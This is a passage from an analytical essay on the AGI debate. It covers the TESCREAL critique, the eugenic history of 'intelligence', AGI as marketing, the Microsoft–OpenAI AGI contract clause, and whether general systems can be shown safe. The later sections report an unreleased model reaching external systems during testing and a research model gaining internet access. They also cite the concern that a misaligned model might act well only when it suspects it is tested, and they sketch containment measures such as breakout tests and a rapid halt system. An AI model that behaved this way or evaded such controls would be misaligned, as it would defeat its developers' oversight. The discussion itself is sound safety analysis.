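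Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the race to AGI, though they do not claim that everyone working on AGI holds them. They accept that many of these people are unaware of how close their views are to the ideologies. In *TESCREALism*, an interview by Sirius (2023), Torres said that the thesis covers the race to AGI, not AI in general, and agreed that many people in Silicon Valley would not even use the word transhumanism. Torres thinks they absorb the vision because it is all around them.

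The concession is sensible, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If an engineer can serve an ideology without believing it, asking engineers what they believe can't refute the claim. Torres's definitions add to the difficulty. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres first describes a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one of its ideologies. Few people would meet the first description, while the second could include someone who gives to malaria charities and reads LessWrong.

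### Eugenics and the idea of intelligence

Bender and Hanna make a related charge against the word "intelligence", and the history of the concept offers them much evidence. Francis Galton argued in 1869 that talent runs in families, and in 1883 he coined the word "eugenics". In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence, g, after comparing children's results in different school subjects. A year later Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised a test to find French pupils who needed extra help. Binet warned against treating its results as a measure of something fixed, but American psychologists such as Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman, both eugenicists, treated them that way. Officials used the tests to label people "feeble-minded", and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century.

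In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested an early version of GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, coding, law and other fields, and reported that it showed "sparks" of AGI. According to Bender and Hanna, in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from their book *The AI Con*, the researchers took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 editorial in the Wall Street Journal. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson had written it to defend *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray which argued, among other things, that differences in intelligence between racial groups are mostly genetic. Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign the editorial, and 52 did. When Bender and Hanna told Bubeck where the definition came from, he and his co-authors quickly removed the definition and the citation.

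Bender and Hanna conclude that discussions of intelligence, in people or machines, are "race science all the way down". The episode does not support a claim that broad. The editorial defined intelligence as a very general ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn from experience. That definition does not mention race or heredity, though the rest of the editorial discusses genes and IQ at length. Bubeck's team could also remove the definition without redoing its tests, so the tests did not depend on *The Bell Curve*. This is also awkward for Microsoft, because it means the definition contributed little to the paper's science.

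Bender and Hanna also write that Bubeck's team had no other source to cite, but Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's were already in print. Psychologists are also still trying to define intelligence. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) tried to bring the human and artificial senses of the word together, while acknowledging that even a widely accepted definition of human intelligence has been hard to reach.

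A bad origin does not by itself discredit a concept. Galton also developed the idea of correlation while studying heredity, and epidemiologists now use it to find out what makes people ill. A concept should be judged by whether its current use still depends on the old assumption, which Bender (2026) identifies as the idea that a single number can represent a person's cognitive abilities. The Centre for Effective Altruism plainly relied on that assumption when it deducted points for a low IQ, and the assumption often underlies talk of superintelligence as simply more of what clever people have. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, compares machines with people at paid work, which doesn't require believing in g or ranking anyone by birth. The history is a good reason to scrutinize any claim that intelligence is one quantity, but it doesn't show that everybody who wants to build AGI is carrying on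 a eugenic project.

### Replies from inside the bundle

Ozy Brennan, who writes about effective altruism, accepts part of the thesis. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will shape the whole future, and that intelligent life should spread to the stars. Brennan likens them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on nothing until someone has to explain liberal democracy to a medieval peasant.

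Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as beliefs that everyone in it holds. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. The objection is fair, and Bender and Hanna make this kind of mistake when they write that Musk and Andreessen both believe AGI could end humanity if developers build it badly. Andreessen has argued the opposite at length, and Torres correctly reports that Andreessen thinks the probability of doom is very low.

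Torres replies that accelerationists and "doomers" want the same future of abundance, immortality and space colonies, but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. That is plausible for the people Torres names, but a worldview that leads one believer to build AGI and another to call for a ban can't alone explain why anyone builds it. How dangerous they think AGI is must be a large part of the explanation. Yet *TESCREAL*, a later reference article by Torres, describes the race as having emerged "to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". It also describes the ideology as requiring people to build AGI as quickly as possible while keeping it under control, which does not fit Yudkowsky's position.

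They also dispute how much the philosophy matters. Torres thinks longtermism is dangerous because very large numbers of future people can outweigh anyone alive today, as Bostrom's arithmetic shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 lives, and that some action lowers the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^−20. The expected gain is 10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives. Bostrom gave a lower figure, 10^20, but both far exceed the eight billion people now living. Taken literally, the calculation would justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. Torres says one reason for leaving longtermism was reading about utopian movements that turned violent, because they too had combined a perfect end with a willingness to add up lives.

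Brennan answers that hardly anyone acts on such sums. Philosophers in these movements mostly regard them as a paradox to solve, and people who work on AI risk generally expect dangerous AI within decades, with a probability far above 10^−20. Anyone who believes that has enough reason to worry about AI for the sake of people alive now. Brennan therefore claims that the real disagreement is factual, since people who think AI might cause extinction in 30 years work on AI, while others worry more about climate change. Brennan does not stick to this claim, however, and ends by saying that the dispute is entirely about what utopia should look like.

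The factual reading fits AI risk better because it explains why people with no stake in posthuman life, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, share the fear. Gebru herself says that neither of them belonged to these movements, and Torres remembers that longtermists once struggled to interest them. Gebru sees Bengio's change of mind as something like a religious conversion, but it could equally be a response to what language models had learned to do by 2023. Neither she nor Torres offers evidence that would decide between the two explanations.

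Brennan also accuses Torres of rejecting technological progress altogether, quoting a call to slow or completely halt innovation. Torres expressed a more moderate view to Sirius, favouring small-scale advanced technology, such as aids for people who can't walk, without the large corporations. Torres also accepted that editing embryos to prevent terrible diseases might be permissible.

Transhumanists have objected too. David Wood, who worked on early smartphones, accepts the transhumanist label but says in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* that longtermism does not guide his decisions and that he wants technology to improve the lives of people living today. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh object from the left in their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". In Bungacast's *Are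 We Living in Fast Times* (2025), they set an alternative futurism against the "bourgeois" kind. Torres acknowledges that there are socialist and anti-libertarian transhumanists, but calls Hughes's influence minor beside Bostrom's. Torres is probably right about Silicon Valley, but the charge then applies to the version of transhumanism that rich people adopted, and wanting to enhance human beings need not lead to that version.

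*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics. It argues that their warnings about millenarianism, the belief in a coming perfect age, echo theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if this is true, it does not make the warnings wrong, which illustrates how little the origins of ideas can prove about anyone's present views.

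### What the builders believe

The best evidence for an ideological motive comes from the years when AGI was unfashionable. In August 2010, Hassabis named AGI as DeepMind's goal at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, which Yudkowsky's institute organised. Legg spoke at these summits and had accepted money from the institute's sister organisation in Canada. Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* the same year, in which he looked forward to people merging with technology. Altman paid to join the waiting list of a company that hopes to preserve brains for later uploading, and he put $180 million into another that aims to lengthen life. Musk has called longtermism a close match for his own philosophy. This evidence comes directly from what people wrote, said or paid for, rather than being inferred from a resemblance.

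Even so, a person can hold a belief without being motivated by it. Hassabis's stated reason, scientific curiosity about the mind, is credible too. The ambition to build AGI also didn't begin with modern transhumanists, since the Dartmouth workshop took place the year before Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism".

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, draws on interviews with many current and former employees to describe what people inside the company believed. Hao recounts that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, told colleagues they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, and that at a staff retreat he burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that had deceived its makers. She describes a split between "Boomers", who wanted to move fast, and "Doomers", who feared catastrophe, and she found sincere believers on both sides. This is evidence against the idea that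 all talk of AGI inside OpenAI was a performance for investors.

Hao also shows that such conviction was useful to OpenAI. The mission attracted researchers whom Google could have paid more, and it gave the company a reason for secrecy and for ever larger models. Her book begins with a line that Altman posted in 2013, that the most successful people create religions. Altman added that starting a company seemed to be the best way to do so. Hao's evidence therefore suggests that many of the staff sincerely believed, and that Altman understood what belief could do for a business. How far he shares their belief is harder to establish from the outside.

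Other writers make the comparison with religion more directly. Meghan O'Gieblyn, an essayist who grew up as an evangelical Christian and lost her faith at Bible college, describes in *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021) how she then became absorbed in the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions. She came to see that they offered what she had given up: resurrection, a perfected body and an end to history. She also cites historical links to Christianity. The Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov, an early Cosmist, believed Christians had a duty to raise the dead through science, and Huxley was a friend of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who imagined human minds converging on God.

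In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned journalist, criticizes what he calls an "ideology of technological salvation". He argues that it reduces every problem to a technical one, suits people who profit from growth, and promises an escape from death and other limits. He also disputes the science, for instance by arguing that living on Mars would be far harder than Musk suggests. Unlike comparisons with religion, such objections bear on whether the promises are true. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender recommend Becker's book alongside Gebru and Torres's paper.

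The likeness to religion is real, but it is an analogy. Many secular causes also involve a coming catastrophe, a duty to prevent it and a better world afterwards, and Brennan points out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. A refusal to change one's mind would be a stronger sign of faith, and the record on that is mixed. Yudkowsky first wanted to bring about the Singularity, but in the 2000s he decided that it might destroy humanity and gave up the plan. He remained convinced that superintelligence would determine everything.

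The accelerationists state their beliefs openly, so less has to be inferred. For a while in 2023 Andreessen's Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList", perhaps partly as a joke. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, he called AI a philosopher's stone and listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the enemy's ideas. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos and founded the chip company Extropic, helped start effective accelerationism in 2022. Its founding texts argue that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, that intelligence is the best way to do this, and that people should speed the process up. The texts profess no particular loyalty to biological life. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's view that effective accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical"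 visions of the future. That overstates the similarity, because some accelerationists would consider it a success if machines replaced humanity, while most effective altruists would consider it a catastrophe.

The scholarly article *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* argues that "up-wing" thinking, which puts radical technological progress above left and right, now has great influence in big technology companies and the US government. Its adherents expect technology to make political and ethical disputes unnecessary. A milder version of this expectation appears whenever a company offers AGI as the answer to poverty or climate change, problems that persist partly because people disagree about who should pay.

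Ideology explains the start of the race better than its present size. In 2010 few investors expected to make money from AGI and most researchers laughed at it, so the people who founded and funded DeepMind needed some other reason. For several of them, belief in the Singularity was part of that reason. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, investors no longer needed an ideological reason. Torres wrote in 2023 that Microsoft and Google were after profit, but that the ideology was an equally integral part of the picture. The balance has since shifted towards money. Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, far more than Bankman-Fried did. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba say they are pursuing AGI too, and the ideology's history, which is set mostly in California and Oxford, does little to explain why.

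## Is AGI a sales pitch, and can it be tested for safety?

A company that promises a machine able to do everything can pitch it to every investor, customer and government, but the promise gives safety testers nothing definite to test. Critics argue that the vagueness that makes AGI easy to sell also makes it hard to hold anyone to the promise. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts vaguely defined technologies with insulin. A diabetes drug either controls blood sugar or doesn't, and its makers can't easily recover from a failure. Promoters of a vaguer technology can change what they promise and keep raising money.

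Some promises about AGI do have dates. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any person by around the end of 2025. The deadline passed without general agreement that this had happened, and investors kept funding AI. This supports Belsunces Gonçalves's argument, since missing even a dated promise has few consequences when nobody has settled what would fulfil it.

### What the word sells

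Bender and Hanna argue that AGI is a sales pitch, at length in *The AI Con* (2025) and more briefly in *The Myth of AGI*. They argue that "AI" inspired awe until marketers overused it, and that companies now say "AGI" for the same effect. In their view, the word makes a program that predicts text sound like something that could run social services or stop climate change. It attracts private capital and, increasingly, public money. It also lets companies excuse present harm by promising future abundance. Their best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that people should not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change.

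Other examples are weaker. When California's governor suggested that technology could help with traffic and homelessness, the term was "AI", not "AGI". Hanna and Bender also link promises of AGI to the US House of Representatives' vote for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the ban in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, so the promises cannot have had much influence there.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, likewise argues that presenting AGI as always close keeps money flowing into data centres. It compares the present with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The US government spent a billion dollars on that programme, partly out of fear of Japan, and it failed to meet its own goals. But almost nobody used the term AGI then. Grand promises about AI can evidently attract public money without the term, so dropping it would not end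 the practice.

*The AI Con* is least convincing on what AI can do. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, argues that Bender and Hanna describe the AI of 2020, and notes that they admit to not using the technology. The review points to new mathematical proofs and automated coding. Two later results have strengthened both points, and readers of *The AI Con* would not have expected either. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code into another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. In October 2026, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof, produced by an internal Anthropic model, that overturned two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems.

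The reviewer also finds it odd that Bender and Hanna expect AI to replace workers without making work more productive. But this can happen if employers believe the sales pitch and replace people with software that does their jobs badly. Even a company with a very capable model can use the word AGI to claim more for the model than anyone has shown.

There is also unusually direct evidence about whether the people making the AGI sales pitch believe it. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in April 2026, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists private messages between OpenAI's founders. In September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they would give up equity to work with him, but feared that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Their concern about who would control AGI suggests that they thought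 it could be built. A year later, Altman wrote that he did not plan to take equity, though he might want some if OpenAI ended up building something valuable that was not AGI.

The founders also saw publicity as a way to recruit. Musk wrote in 2015 that the whole point of the announcement launching OpenAI was to attract talent, and Sutskever argued in 2016 that sharing research was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. In 2018, OpenAI's terms for investors advised them to think of their money as a donation, since they might lose it all and it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The warning was honest, but it also implied that the payoff could be very large. The documents are strong evidence against the idea that the founders invented AGI as a marketing story. They are less informative about the company OpenAI became, in which Microsoft's stake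 of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion by October 2025.

### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing, because building a product would mean changing its focus. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights if OpenAI reached AGI, so the term needed a legal meaning. The announcement described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. When the contract became public at the trial, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that it used the Charter's definition.

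The companies later added a financial condition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a report by The Information that the systems also had to generate the maximum returns due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison records that the condition dated from a 2023 agreement and concerned the ability to earn the money. The figure came from the cap on what investors could earn, so the condition mainly protected Microsoft's licence until OpenAI's technology could repay its backers, though critics often quote the figure as OpenAI's real definition of AGI. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

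OpenAI alone could still decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. The new terms also made a declaration less consequential, since Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. If the panel confirmed AGI, however, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would still end. Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that these terms had not changed.

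The terms changed two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement did not mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect. When Brockman said in September that OpenAI had reached AGI, no payment in the published terms depended on whether he was right.

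The clause is poor evidence of what either company thought AGI was, because a contract exists to settle who bears a risk, and it can do that without an accurate definition of AGI. A very profitable advertising system could meet a profit target without being able to do much else, while a highly capable system might miss it if OpenAI gave it away. The clause does show that the Charter's definition was too loose for large sums to depend on it. The companies tried a profit target, then a panel, and finally removed the question from the contract. They bargained over a declaration of AGI for years, so they plainly thought one was possible, but Microsoft reportedly feared an early announcement rather than the machine itself.

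Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones in February 2025 and proposed an economic test instead. "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10 percent," he said, as the AI Now Institute notes. At that rate the world economy would double about every seven years, compared with about every 23 years at 3%. Nobody can pass this test by choosing a convenient benchmark, but it shares a drawback with the definition of transformative AI: the result comes late. Nadella also had an interest in dismissing self-declared milestones, because OpenAI could then still threaten Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI on its own.

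### Why a declaration might change little

Growth of 10% might not follow even if a company built AGI. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project reached an unmistakable milestone when the bomb exploded, and the weapon affected the world at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither a clear milestone nor an immediate effect. Before AI can change an industry, companies have to turn it into useful products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to adapt the law. Electricity and computing took decades to spread through this process.

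Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, from power, which is how much it can change the world around it. Power depends on what people allow. An AI might know enough to do a medical researcher's job, but it could not do that job if society did not let it run large experiments on patients. Whether a machine outperforms people at work, the test in OpenAI's Charter, therefore depends partly on the workplace and cannot be measured in a laboratory. They conclude that a declaration of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act differently, while AI companies have strong reasons to make one, including their valuations and their ability to recruit.

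The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Most of the measured benefit has thus come from spending in anticipation of what AI will do and from rising share prices, rather than from work that AI has done. This is what one would expect if the critics were right about hype.

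The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang give a reason to prefer the slow-adoption explanation. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. One would not expect useless tools to produce 30% more finished software, though they could still raise coding activity. Much of the gain seems to be lost between writing code and giving people a program they want. Neither finding rules out faster growth later, and both largely reflect models older than GPT-6 Astra.

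The argument from adoption is weaker for harms than for benefits. A hospital has to adopt an AI system before patients can benefit, but a model that breaks into computers can do damage before it has any customers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while it strengthened its safeguards. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the model's capability had given it power that its developers had not intended. They do allow for one such exception, AI that rapidly improves itself, and recommend early warning systems for it. This does not make AGI a useful milestone, because a system could acquire the specific abilities that matter here before or after meeting any definition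 of AGI.

### The case that AGI is unsafe by design

Gebru and Torres object to AGI on grounds that would apply even if nobody were selling it. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Engineers can show that a system is safe only by testing it under the conditions in which people will use it.
2. To do that, they must first define those uses and conditions.
3. AGI, as a system for doing almost anything, has no defined set of uses.
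4. Engineers therefore cannot show that AGI is safe.
5. Since nobody should build a powerful system without being able to show that it is safe, researchers should work on defined tasks instead.

When a program has a defined use, such as finding tumours in medical scans, testers can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. Suppose they run it on 10,000 scans, chosen at random from those it will be used on, and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on no more than about 0.03% of scans. This limit holds only for similar scans. If a hospital buys a different scanner or treats younger patients, the testers have to check again.

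An all-purpose system has no such population of cases. Its developer could sample last month's conversations, but users will make new kinds of requests next month, and some will deliberately look for cases the sample missed. Even a low average failure rate can mean many failures at scale. A system that handled a billion requests a week and failed on 0.03% of them would fail 300,000 times a week. To show by this method that a catastrophic failure occurs less than once in a billion requests, testers would need about three billion trials without one.

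A defined task does not guarantee a good test either. *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Epic misjudged the conditions the tool would face, even though it had only one purpose. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra told Narayanan that developers need to see their systems fail in the real world to improve them, but that people may not want to be the guinea pigs. Narrow systems are easier to test than general ones, but the difference is one of degree.

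The first premise is also too strong as a general rule. Engineers do not test a bridge under every possible load, because physics lets them calculate what it will bear. Employers do not test a new employee on every task either. They rely on references, supervision, the law and long experience of people. Neither comparison applies well to current AI. No theory lets developers predict a large language model's behaviour as reliably as mechanics lets engineers predict that of steel, and a model's bad judgement, unlike an employee's, can appear in a million copies at once. For current models the premise is close to true, unless developers can find another way to establish safety.

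### Limits, named dangers and safety cases

One reply is that developers can limit each deployment even if the underlying model is general. A hospital that uses a language model only to summarise discharge letters can check a sample of the summaries, much as the testers did with the scans. Engineers likewise certify an aircraft's control computer for that use, without having to show that computers are safe in general. This reply works for the hospital, largely because the hospital is doing what Gebru and Torres recommend. It does not work for an assistant that a company offers to everyone for any purpose, which is what AGI is promised to be.

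Developers cannot list everything people will do with a model, so another approach is to start from specific harms and ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers some models that only its own staff use, where the risk is that a model will get round human oversight.

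This answers the second premise, because a test for help with bioweapons needs no list of the model's ordinary uses, but it has two gaps. First, testers find only the dangers someone has thought to name, and failing to draw out an ability does not prove the model lacks it. Second, the company judges its own work. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, though a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The same leaders decide whether to release products the business needs to sell, so the critics' charge of commercial motives bears directly on how far to trust the process.

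A safety case is more demanding. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write safety cases. The developer has to state a claim, break it into smaller claims and support each one, so that a reviewer can see where the argument might fail. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

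The measures OpenAI described suggest how a safety case for training might work. The main claim would be that a model cannot cause serious harm outside the company during training. One supporting claim would be that the model cannot reach the internet. The evidence would include that it has no live connection and that OpenAI's strongest models failed to break out when told to try. Another supporting claim would be that staff can stop a model that misbehaves, since a central system can halt its output within 35 seconds of an order. A reviewer could then ask whether anyone would notice the problem in time to give the order, and how much a fast system could do in 35 seconds.

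Such a case does not require a list of everything the model can do, just as a laboratory can show that its doors and filters contain a virus without knowing every disease the virus might cause. However, a capable model, unlike a virus, might look for a way out. The case also covers only a stated use, here training behind barriers. Once a company releases a model to do anything its customers want, those barriers are gone and the model's use is again undefined.

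Safety researchers at the large companies share much of the critics' doubt about testing. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that a misaligned model, one that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions, might behave well whenever it suspected a test. They therefore propose that developers train and supervise the model so that it shares their aims, but also monitor it and restrict its access as if that training had failed. The paper only outlines how these measures might combine into a safety case for AGI.

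The paper differs from the critics on which failures matter most. It divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment. According to the paper, ordinary safety practice should keep mistakes from causing the most severe harm. Gebru and Torres doubt that ordinary practice can work at all for a system without a defined use. Many of the harms that concern them, such as discrimination and the concentration of power, fall into the categories the paper mostly leaves aside.

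The other disagreement is about what to do given that AGI is hard to test. Critics conclude that companies should not build it. Yudkowsky reaches nearly the same conclusion, though he expects the technology to work too well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind conclude that they need better safeguards while they go on building. If less careful developers would build AGI anyway, as OpenAI's founders feared, one company's refusal would do little to reduce the danger. The AI Now Institute replies that this appearance of inevitability is part of the pitch, because it discourages governments from stepping in. OpenAI's autumn pause shows that a leading company can stop on its own, but eleven days is too short to show whether rivals would have used a longer pause to overtake it.
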